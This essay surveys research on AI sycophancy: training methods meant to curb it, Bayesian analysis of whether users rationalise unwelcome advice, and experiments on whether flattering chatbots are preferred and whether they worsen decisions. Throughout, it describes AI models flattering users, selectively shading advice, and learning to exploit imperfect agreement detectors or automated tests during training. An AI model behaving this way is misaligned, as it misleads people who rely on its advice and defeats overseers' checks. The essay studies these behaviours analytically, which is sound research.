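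A simulator trained on perfect feedback would probably not flatter the founder, because its training would not have rewarded flattery. It would tell her what a competent grader would conclude about her venture. This could be good advice, but it would fail her when the AI could see something the grader would miss. Byrnes's worry about advice that goes against conventional wisdom would therefore remain.

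### Penalising agreement

Where the feedback is biased, Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward directly. When a user's message conveys a false view, they replace the reward r with:

corrected reward = r − λA

A is 1 if the answer endorses the false view and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the penalty is:

λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)}

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β × reward) for endorsing answers and for the others. If ordinary training would not increase endorsement, the penalty λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is just large enough to keep endorsement at its starting rate. In the example where endorsements earn 1.0 and corrections earn 0.5, λ is 0.5 and the rate stays at 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of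 what else the model learns from people's votes.

The penalty stops preference training from adding sycophancy, but it doesn't remove what is already there. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SmolLM3 scored slightly lower on the advice measure after preference training than before it, so there was no increase for a cap at the starting level to prevent. Developers could instead cap sycophancy at the base model's level. That might reduce the habit of giving way to objections, which Yao and colleagues found largely absent from base models. It would do less to reduce deference to claims in the user's first message, which base models also show.

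The formula also requires somebody to know that the user's view is false. Developers can check this for trivia questions, but not for the founder's prospects. If they penalised all agreement instead, they would teach the AI to argue with founders who are right.

Training would also need a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that an answer can support a view through selective framing, and that an AI trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. An AI that lost reward for saying "your plan is good" could still write four paragraphs about the plan's strengths. The penalty might then replace open flattery with selective emphasis, which the founder would find harder to notice.

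The researchers have not tested their version of the penalty in a full training run. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman that subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. This reduced sycophancy when a program picked the highest-scoring of several answers. It is unclear whether the more precise penalty would preserve more of the benefits of preference training than cruder ones do.

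### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Human preferences matter less if a program assigns the reward, for example by running tests on code or checking a proof. If such a reward still favours agreement with a mistaken user, Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a badly specified check. Developers can fix a faulty check more easily than they can change what millions of people like to hear.

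Rewarding correct answers would improve advice only if the benefit spread from questions that a program can check to questions that it can't. In the clearest recent result, Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions more often after its developers had rewarded it for verifiable answers. The result comes from one small model, and the study doesn't establish why agreement rose. But it shows that a model can end up more agreeable on matters of opinion even when the reward doesn't depend on people's votes.

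The theorem suggests a reason for caution even when training appears to go well. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether pieces of code are correct. If the labels are all accurate, the AI may learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These would lead to different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. An automatic test can replace the engineer, but it also misses some faults, and an AI that has learned to pass it may not have learned anything about candour.

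### Debate between AIs

Debate might help because a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone may still recognise a good objection once the opposing AI raises it. This could be especially useful against shading. If one AI gives the founder four paragraphs on her plan's strengths, the other can win by pointing out what the first left out, such as the number of similar ventures that have failed.

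Sharma and colleagues' results for Claude 2 offer some indirect support for debate, since the reward model was far more likely to prefer a correction when it was explained. Arguments can therefore improve a judgment, though even explained corrections often lost on the hardest misconceptions. A real debate might do better, because this comparison involved a single correction and no exchange of arguments.

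Debate still rewards the AIs for persuading the judge. If judges enjoy hearing that bold plans succeed, the debaters will learn to say so, and each will try to sound hopeful. In terms of the theorem, debate gives the evaluator better information, so the evaluator is wrong in fewer situations. An AI that has learned what convinces judges would still differ from an honest one in those situations.

### Training on forecasts that later resolve

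Forecasting goes further by grading the AI against actual events. Developers ask the AI for the probability of a future event, wait for the outcome, and reward the AI according to how close its forecast was. With a suitable formula, called a proper scoring rule, the AI gets the highest expected reward by reporting the probability it actually believes.

A common scoring rule penalizes a forecast by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an AI believes that a venture has a 30% chance of succeeding. If it reports 30%, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If it reports 60% to please the founder, its expected penalty rises to 0.30. A number is also harder to slant than a page of prose, because the founder can see that 30% is low.

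An AI trained to match prediction market prices would learn to simulate traders, because prices reflect what traders currently believe. Training it on the eventual outcomes avoids this, provided that whoever records them does so correctly.

The difficulty comes when the AI moves from forecasts to advice. Friedl and colleagues note that scoring rules reward an honest report in the situation where the reward applies, whereas solving the latent-knowledge problem requires training that makes an AI honest when no reward will follow. The founder's question may take years to resolve, so few questions like it can have contributed to training. It may also never resolve, because if the AI advises her against investing and she listens, nobody finds out what would have happened to her savings. The same is true of Byrnes's question about which politician to elect, because voters never see how the losing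 candidate would have governed. Whether a safety method will work on a superintelligence does have an answer, but we could learn it too late to use it in training.

An AI trained on thousands of resolved forecasts might still be candid on such questions, though developers can't guarantee that kind of generalisation from behaviour alone, according to the theorem. But training on forecasts is a better starting point than training on votes, because it never rewards the AI for cheering the user up.

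### Why Byrnes expects these methods to help only with training

The limit that Byrnes sees in debate and prediction markets arises because both methods change how an AI earns its reward but not what the founder wants to hear. She still decides which AI to use and whether to believe it.

A long record of accurate forecasts might make the founder's dismissal less reasonable, so Byrnes's claim may be slightly too strong. But the record would mostly cover questions whose answers were known quickly, and he expects people to make the excuse that AIs are good at those questions and bad at the rest. Debate could even make dismissal easier, because a debate that was fair to both sides would have to give the founder the strongest available case for investing her savings, and she could adopt that case as her own.

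## If the AI gives unwelcome advice, will people explain it away?

Even if training goes well and the founder's AI tells her plainly to keep her savings, she can still explain the advice away. She could use Byrnes's sample excuse that AIs are good only where answers are quick to check. He adds another excuse for questions about what somebody should do, which is that they involve trade-offs and there is no reason to trust an AI with those.

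### When the excuse is right

The excuse about checking is partly sound, since training on checkable questions can't guarantee good answers to other questions. A founder who says an AI can't have learned to judge businesses holds a defensible technical view, even if they know nothing about training.

Many people seem to trust AI less on some kinds of task before any AI has disappointed them. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people trusted AI more, and thought it fairer, on tasks that looked objective or measurable than on tasks that seemed to call for human feeling. Someone who holds this view in advance and applies it to every answer isn't rationalising, but the view also gives a user who dislikes an AI's advice a reason to dismiss it.

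The excuse about trade-offs applies to only part of the founder's question. She alone can say how much she would mind losing the money or regret never having tried. But the question also depends on how likely a venture like hers is to fail, and knowing her own preferences gives her no special knowledge of that. If she uses those preferences to dismiss a forecast of failure, she is rationalising.

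### How much doubt is reasonable?

It can be rational to trust an adviser less because it disagrees with you, and a small calculation shows by how much. Suppose the founder is 80% sure that her venture will succeed, and her AI will answer yes or no. A good adviser is always right, a bad one says yes or no at random, and she starts at even odds on which kind she has. From her point of view, a good adviser has an 80% chance of saying yes and a bad one a 50% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new level of trust that the adviser is good:

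after a yes: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

after a no: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

Her trust in the adviser drops by 21 points when the answer is no, and this isn't a mistake on her part. Because she can't check the adviser against the facts, she judges it by what she already believes.

The same calculation obliges her to become less sure of her plan. Before asking, she should expect to hear no 35% of the time. In 20 of those 35 points, a bad adviser is condemning a venture that will succeed, and in the other 15 the venture really will fail. After a no, her confidence should therefore fall from 80% to 20/35, or 57%. The results depend on how sure she was to begin with:

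| Confidence in the venture beforehand | Trust in the adviser after a yes | Trust in the adviser after a no | Confidence in the venture after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 62% | 29% | 57% |
| 95% | 66% | 9% | 86% |

If a founder's initial confidence is p, a single no from the AI lowers it to 50% only if her initial trust in the AI was 2p − 1. That is 60% for a founder who was 80% sure and 90% for one who was 95% sure. Repeated disagreement also reduces her trust. If the AI contradicts her on three unrelated questions that she can't check, and she was 80% sure of her answer to each, her trust falls from 50% to about 6%. A candid AI can therefore lose a user who holds many mistaken beliefs, even if she never reasons badly. Some models of the market for AI advice build on the same reasoning.

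All of this assumes that a bad adviser guesses. Suppose instead that a bad adviser flatters, saying yes 90% of the time regardless of the truth. A no then raises the founder's trust from 50% to 67%, because a flatterer rarely says no, and her confidence in the venture should fall from 80% to 27%. A yes lowers her trust slightly, to 47%. AI advisers can be ignorant and can flatter, but these faults call for opposite reactions to bad news. Byrnes's sample excuse mentions only ignorance. A founder who remembers that AIs can be ignorant when hers says no, but forgets that they can flatter when hers says yes, is considering their faults only when it suits her.

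People are rationalising when they demand more proof of an unwelcome answer than of a welcome one, by more than Bayesian updating explains. The founder would be doing this if she trusted the AI less after a no but stayed 80% sure of her plan, or if she demanded a record of successful business forecasts from an AI whose yes she would have accepted without one. But the calculation can't detect wishful thinking in her initial confidence. If she is 80% sure only because she would love the venture to succeed, she can apply Bayes' rule perfectly from then on and still end up believing what she wants to believe.

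### Do people trust AI less when they dislike its verdict?

Liu and Moore looked for a double standard in three experiments with 804 people in total. They registered their predictions in advance. Participants read short stories in which a bank or a court uses a reliable AI to find unusual patterns in its staff's decisions. In one story, the AI finds that a loan manager has rejected unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, it finds that a judge has sided unusually often with claims against corporations over pollution. The first finding suits liberal intuitions and the second suits conservative ones. Participants rated whether the bank or court should investigate the person, whether they trusted the AI's judgement and whether the AI was fair.

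People were more willing to act on verdicts that suited their politics, even after the researchers allowed for their general attitudes to AI. In the first experiment, each standardised unit of conservatism was associated with a 0.31 standard deviation increase in willingness to act on conservative verdicts relative to liberal ones (95% interval 0.15 to 0.47). In the second, the increase was 0.19. The third experiment measured attitudes to LGBTQ+ rights and the environment directly, and asked whether the employee should be suspended during the investigation. The effects were 0.22 and 0.29, again favouring verdicts that suited the participant.

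Byrnes's excuse is about trust, but the results for trust were weaker. The effect was 0.13 in the first experiment, with an interval that included zero, and 0.20 in the second. In the third, it was 0.12 on LGBTQ+ rights and close to zero on the environment. People who believe the AI equally can still differ in their willingness to act. Somebody may accept that the judge often rules against polluters but see nothing to investigate.

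The experiments also can't distinguish rationalisation from rational distrust. Someone who thinks prejudice against gay couples is common should find the loan manager's case more credible than someone who thinks it's rare. The researchers measured participants' sympathies but not these expectations. Liu and Moore acknowledge that such effects can reflect rational processing. Their participants leaned left, and in the first two experiments liberals showed the larger shift, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

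Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied a case in which the AI has acquired a political reputation. Users of the social network X can ask Grok or Perplexity, two AI chatbots, to check a post. In nearly 1.7 million English-language requests from February to September 2025, the people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse held for Perplexity. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, which didn't happen when they knew it came from Perplexity.

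A chatbot's name can be legitimate evidence of its reliability. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6% of the time and flatly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time, so it is reasonable to care which one is answering. But their records gave little reason for strong partisan loyalty. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. To show that people are rationalising, we would need to see the same people accept Grok's welcome verdicts and reject its unwelcome ones more than their prior beliefs justify. A split between parties doesn't establish that. The study does suggest that users who can't fault an answer will still be able to dismiss it as just what that company's AI would say.

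### Avoiding the reasons behind welcome advice

People can also protect a comfortable conclusion by not asking about it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers for a private American lender that was making real $10,000 loans. Ben Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that 2,512 participants considered pairs of unemployed borrowers. An AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans. Before deciding, they could look at an explanation of the AI's prediction. Chan randomly assigned some participants a bonus that depended on repayment.

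*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants looked at the AI's prediction, but only about 45% of those offered an explanation looked at the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, people whose bonus depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people on neutral pay. This gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones. Reading an explanation could lose participants money, because those who learned that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation and so give up the profitable choice.

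Of these studies, Chan's comes closest to isolating a motive. Because he assigned the pay at random, the two groups should have started with the same opinion of the AI, so a difference in honest distrust can't easily explain why one group looked away more often. But these participants were protecting advice that suited them from scrutiny, whereas Byrnes is writing about people who dismiss advice that doesn't suit them. The experiment therefore shows one side of the double standard, which is that people don't question welcome advice as they would unwelcome advice. For example, a founder who likes an AI's answer may never ask how the AI reached it.

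Even so, a person who doesn't ask for reasons may fail to see their value. In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict over fairness. An AI labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, since a label based on the gap would now be misleading, yet participants offered 25.6% less for it. After Chan guided them through the logic, their offers rose by 23.7%.

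### People who follow AI too readily

Experimenters have had very little trouble getting people to accept bad AI advice, which suggests that people don't easily dismiss what an AI tells them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology students 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then had them discuss five of these with an AI advisor. On the first four, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The instructions warned students that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically.

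The researchers told some students the correct answer after each conversation and left others to judge for themselves. The table gives the share who adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question:

| Fifth question | Students learned the correct answers? | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
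| One they were unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they were sure about, and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they were sure about, and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

In Experiment 3, students began about 95% confident in a correct answer. By the simple calculation, an adviser who disagrees without giving reasons should lower such a student's confidence to 50% only if she was already 90% sure the adviser was good. Without feedback, an AI that only stated its answer persuaded 16 to 19% of students, while one that could talk with them persuaded 38 to 48%. Arguments are evidence too, so changing one's mind after a conversation is not irrational in itself, but on this question the AI's arguments were all for a wrong answer.

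*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about obscure visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI less often and got 17% right, a small improvement.

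An older experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), gave people an AI's verdicts on political headlines. The AI identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve how well people told true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. People were less likely to believe true headlines that the AI had wrongly called false, so at least some of them accepted its mistakes.

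These results are evidence against a general tendency to dismiss AI answers. They are weaker evidence about unwelcome advice, because people had little reason to prefer one answer over another. Hardly anyone minds which vehicle a film character drives, and a student loses nothing by giving up a wrong idea about physics. The founder, however, wants a particular answer. The small payments in the film experiments suggest that people are more careful when they have something to lose by being wrong, but no participant risked losing a plan she loved.

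Studies of people with strong convictions are a harder test of Byrnes's argument. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Jones and colleagues cite that result and newer ones in which language models changed political opinions as effectively as professional consultants and expert debaters. Conspiracy believers can dismiss an AI by supposing that its builders are part of the plot, and political partisans have excuses of their own. If a conversation with an AI can still change these people's minds, it might also change a founder's.

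One reason may be that an AI can answer the excuse. If the founder objects that it can't judge her drive, it can agree and point out that most of the founders who failed had plenty of drive. In Experiment 3, conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, while the bare answers persuaded 17%. But participants in persuasion studies have agreed to hold the conversation, whereas a founder can close the window. The studies also usually measure how strongly people agree with a statement before and after, and a founder can agree with the AI and invest anyway. The AI's success also doesn't show that the truth of its answers persuaded people. Jones and colleagues found that, on the question that followed the advisor's track record, the AI was no more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones. It was more persuasive when arguing for true answers in students' first conversations,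 which covered questions they felt sure about.

What people say about AI can also be a poor guide to what they do. Liu and Moore cite a 2024 study by Aydin and Malle in which AI and human legal advisers were equally persuasive, although people trusted and approved of the humans more. Students in Experiment 2 were about as likely to follow the advisor that had always been wrong as the one that had always been right, yet in a survey afterwards they rated the wrong one as less accurate. So if most people in a survey refused to take moral advice from a machine, the survey would exaggerate how often they would ignore it. But some of Liu and Moore's participants considered the AI trustworthy and fair and still didn't want to act on its verdict, and a founder could treat advice she dislikes the same way.

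### Would a published track record remove the excuse?

An adviser's track record changes how much people rely on it. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems that they had seen or been told were more accurate. In their Experiment 3, students who received feedback followed the reliable adviser about three times as often as the unreliable one. Past accuracy also mattered when the AI gave only a bare answer, which persuaded 25% of students if the AI had been right before and 6% if it had been wrong. This suggests that publishing track records could help, because people seem able to learn that a source is worth following without first building a rapport with it.

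But those students had just watched the advisor succeed or fail on questions of the same kind. Students who got no feedback learned nothing useful from four wrong answers in a row. A published record falls between these conditions, because the founder would be reading about answers to other people's questions, checked by someone she may not know. She would also have to believe that the company hadn't picked only the flattering results.

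A record on easily checked questions would not weaken Byrnes's excuse, because it would only confirm what the founder has already conceded. To weaken it, a company would need a record on ventures, policies and other matters that take years to settle. By then the AI that earned the record will probably have been replaced, and the founder could fairly say that the record belongs to a different system. For example, Jones and colleagues ran their first experiments on a February 2025 version of GPT-4.5, and OpenAI had withdrawn the model by the time they wrote up the results.

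Companies could partly solve this by testing each new model on old cases, as long as it hadn't already learned their outcomes. They could also report encouraging and discouraging forecasts separately. Suppose the founder learned that 80% of the ventures an AI had advised against failed, while only half of those it had recommended succeeded. She could no longer call the AI ignorant only when it advised against a venture, because its discouraging forecasts had been more reliable than its encouraging ones. She could still say that her venture was an exception, but she would have to explain why, and the AI could respond to her reasons.

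An AI's good record also makes people easier to mislead when it is wrong. In Experiment 3, the students most likely to give up a correct answer were those who had just seen the advisor get four questions right. They would have done better to doubt that its skill on those questions extended to this one.

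## Do people prefer flattering AI, and does it worsen their decisions?

If the founder's AI praises her plan, it gives her no unwelcome advice to explain away. Byrnes expects many customers to choose such an AI when they can, and his market route depends on this. But their choice matters much less if flattery doesn't worsen their decisions. Experiments on both points seem to conflict, largely because they compare flattering AI with very different alternatives.

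### Approval or condemnation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. It is the research behind the Stanford report on chatbots that affirm harmful behaviour. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own past.

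People preferred the AI that took their side. Across the experiments, they rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted it 8 to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

In the live conversations described in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one AI was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second AI wasn't candid, since it would have condemned a blameless user too. People evidently prefer approval to condemnation, but they might have liked a fair-minded adviser better than either. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval.

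People can also prefer an agreeable AI without liking flattery. As the founder's case showed, someone who can't check an AI's answer can reasonably trust the AI more when it agrees with her. Because she takes agreement as a sign of accuracy, she should think less of the AI once she learns that it was wrong, while someone who wants comfort might not.

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, have registered a trial that could distinguish between these customers. Participants answer 30 multiple-choice questions, and an AI then responds to each answer. The trial randomizes whether the AI is correct and whether it agrees with the participant. Participants rate the AI's responses before and after learning the right answer, and the earlier ratings resemble the votes that developers use in training.

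Both kinds of customer would sustain demand for an agreeable AI, and they may not realise they have chosen one. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that participants mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the flattering AI as when describing the condemning one. A founder looking for candid advice could therefore settle on a flattering AI and be satisfied with it.

### Choosing between three AIs

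*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral adviser, which the earlier experiments lacked. In the study, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then talked briefly with three unlabelled AIs that ran on the same model. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed impartial and one questioned the user's reasoning.

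When participants chose which AI they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a clear difference. People who chose the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it was the most objective.

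This is close to what Byrnes predicts, since many people chose the agreeable AI for reasons other than the quality of its advice. But more than 45% chose one of the other two, so many people may want a less flattering product. The neutral AI was plainer than an ordinary assistant because a second step removed validating language from its replies, so some people may have rejected it for being cold rather than for being impartial. Each conversation lasted only three turns, which is long enough to tell whether an AI is pleasant but hardly long enough to judge its advice.

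In a longer experiment, sycophantic AI remained appealing for at least three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 people. Most discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI in 12 sessions, while a control group used no AI. People who used the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier sessions.

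### Does more flattery please people more?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and with instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

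The researchers then had 200 people chat with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, on five-point scales and after adjustment for other differences. But the flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

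Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra flattery slightly reduced an AI's appeal. Participants discussed small economic decisions with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, but this difference was only marginally significant. Using a better model had a larger effect than adding flattery, with GPT-5.2 rated 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o.

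These findings are consistent with the three-AI experiment if people like an AI more as it becomes more agreeable, but only until it is about as agreeable as an ordinary assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users want. This would limit how far customers push companies towards flattery. Byrnes's worry would remain, because the ordinary assistant already flatters and a company that made its product markedly more candid would risk lower ratings.

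### Can a candid adviser be popular?

Part of that penalty may come from how the AI expresses disagreement. Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-first version to stay respectful, but people found it less respectful than the others. We can't tell from the experiment whether they disliked its manner or the disagreement itself. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied manner separately from agreement, writing some replies in the style of a close friend and others in a neutral, machine-like style. The warmer style narrowed the agreeing reply's lead in moral trust, but had no clear effect on quality ratings or on people's wish to return.

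An adviser's reasons seem to matter too. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. Suppose a woman who cares a great deal about her family is deciding whether to take a promotion. The first adviser would tell her to turn it down and keep her time with her children, because being present is how she cares for them. The second would also tell her to turn it down, but because that leaves her free for a bigger offer. The third would tell her to take it because the money will help her look after her family.

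Participants chose the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour, 40% of the time. They chose it about 10 percentage points more often than the adviser that shared only their decision, and 8 points more often than the one that shared both their values and their decision.

This result is weaker evidence than it appears that people like being contradicted. Two of the three advisers recommended the favoured decision, and together they received about 60% of the choices. The researchers also inferred that decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may privately have wanted the opposite and found the third adviser the most agreeable. The preference for that adviser weakened when people considered using the same advisers for new tasks, where none was consistently preferred. The study does suggest that people will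 consider a recommendation against their apparent interests if it appeals to something they care about. An AI might be more likely to persuade the founder by pointing out that losing her savings would deprive her of the independence she hopes to gain than by telling her that caution is sensible.

Survey research on politics is more encouraging for candour. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study in which Americans judged AI answers to contentious questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted towards their own party more highly than the other party did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave much higher ratings to answers that people judged unslanted.

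This counts against Byrnes, because nobody can easily check whether a political answer is right. However, the raters had not told the AIs their opinions, so the AIs had no chance to flatter them. An AI that gives an even-handed answer about the death penalty also doesn't tell anyone they are wrong. The founder could welcome a balanced account of new businesses in general and still dislike an AI that concluded hers would probably fail.

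### Does flattering advice push people further?

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the broadest evidence on harm. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten of 30 decision tasks. These included investing money, forecasting share prices, estimating a tax bill, judging an economic policy and sharing money with a stranger. Most tasks carried real payments. Participants read each task, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. By default, their opening message told the chatbot which way they were leaning, but they could edit it.

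The ordinary chatbot did favour the user's leaning. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the leaning than one that opposed it, which is a form of shading. The researchers then measured polarisation, meaning how far apart people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up. If the chatbot simply encouraged everyone, the gap should have grown. It shrank instead, as the table shows in standard deviations, a measure of how much choices normally vary:

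| Condition | Share of the AI's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups' final choices |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | None | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

So the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic one, the gap was about the same as with no chat. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the estimated gap was smaller with the ordinary chatbot than with no chat. The ordinary chatbot's effect didn't differ significantly between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. Only one task showed a marginally significant increase in the gap, and it was about how much people would pay for coffee.

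Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would increase polarisation. It reduced polarisation instead, though the size of the reduction depends a little on the measure. Some tasks offered only two options, and any added randomness in those choices would tend to bring the groups together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with how sure people were of the best option, the overall reduction was smaller, at 0.13 standard deviations.

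Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because it also gave people information. Someone who leans toward one option has probably thought less about the reasons against it, so she learns more from the opposing arguments than from the supporting ones. An ordinary assistant might give the founder six arguments for investing and four against, and she may already have thought of all six but not the four. Users may also have learned to discount an AI's enthusiasm, as employers discount a glowing reference.

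A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because someone leaning toward the right choice can be talked out of it. In the tasks with correct answers, however, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. On matters of preference, the researchers could show only that people felt more certain they had chosen well, which they take as a sign that the chatbot informed them. Their own results give a reason to doubt this, because the more sycophantic chatbot tended to reduce errors less than the ordinary one (though the difference wasn't always statistically significant) while making people more certain.

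Flattery therefore made the chatbot less helpful, even though the chatbot still narrowed the gap. Across the tasks, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments went with a gap about 0.011 standard deviations wider. If that relationship is causal and holds across the whole range, a chatbot that gave equal numbers of arguments for and against would have reduced the gap by about 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.22, and a chatbot would begin to widen the gap once a little over 80% of its arguments supported the user. These figures are rough because the tasks differed in many other ways. But Byrnes is asking whether people will get honest advice, and a founder who does slightly better with a flattering AI than with none could still miss much of the benefit of a candid one.

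### Is the chatbot typical?

The result would be less reassuring if the experiment's chatbot were unusually restrained, so the researchers sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the supporting and opposing arguments in the replies. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version told to build up the user's confidence. Models had become only slightly more sycophantic since 2024, and the trend was not statistically significant. At that rate, they would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the confidence-building version, which still didn't polarise people.

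Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people seek out AI for tasks where it is more polarising. Before each conversation, they asked participants whether they would rather use the chatbot for that task or a later one. Participants wanted it more for complex tasks and those with correct answers, and less for moral ones, but showed no tendency to want it more where it was more polarising. The chatbot moderated the leanings of weekly AI users more than those of less frequent users.

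This evidence counts against the idea that the market is steadily making AI more flattering, at least on questions of this kind. But it comes mostly from first replies to small economic problems, and a model that gives balanced advice about a savings account may behave differently when a user describes a quarrel with her sister.

### What happens when people discuss their own conduct?

Cheng and colleagues found larger and more worrying effects in that kind of conversation. After discussing a real conflict, people who had talked with the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who had talked with the condemning AI. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of the flattered group apologised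 or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the condemned group.

In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written a reply and others that an AI had. Participants who were told it was an AI trusted the writer less and rated the reply lower, but the reply influenced them just as much as it did the others.

Here too, the size of the harm is uncertain because the experiments compared a flattering AI with a condemning one. The flattering AI may have made people more self-righteous, or the condemning AI may have made them more apologetic, and the experiments can't separate these effects. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict at least provided a standard for judging the participants to be in the wrong. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so refusing to apologise wasn't necessarily a mistake.

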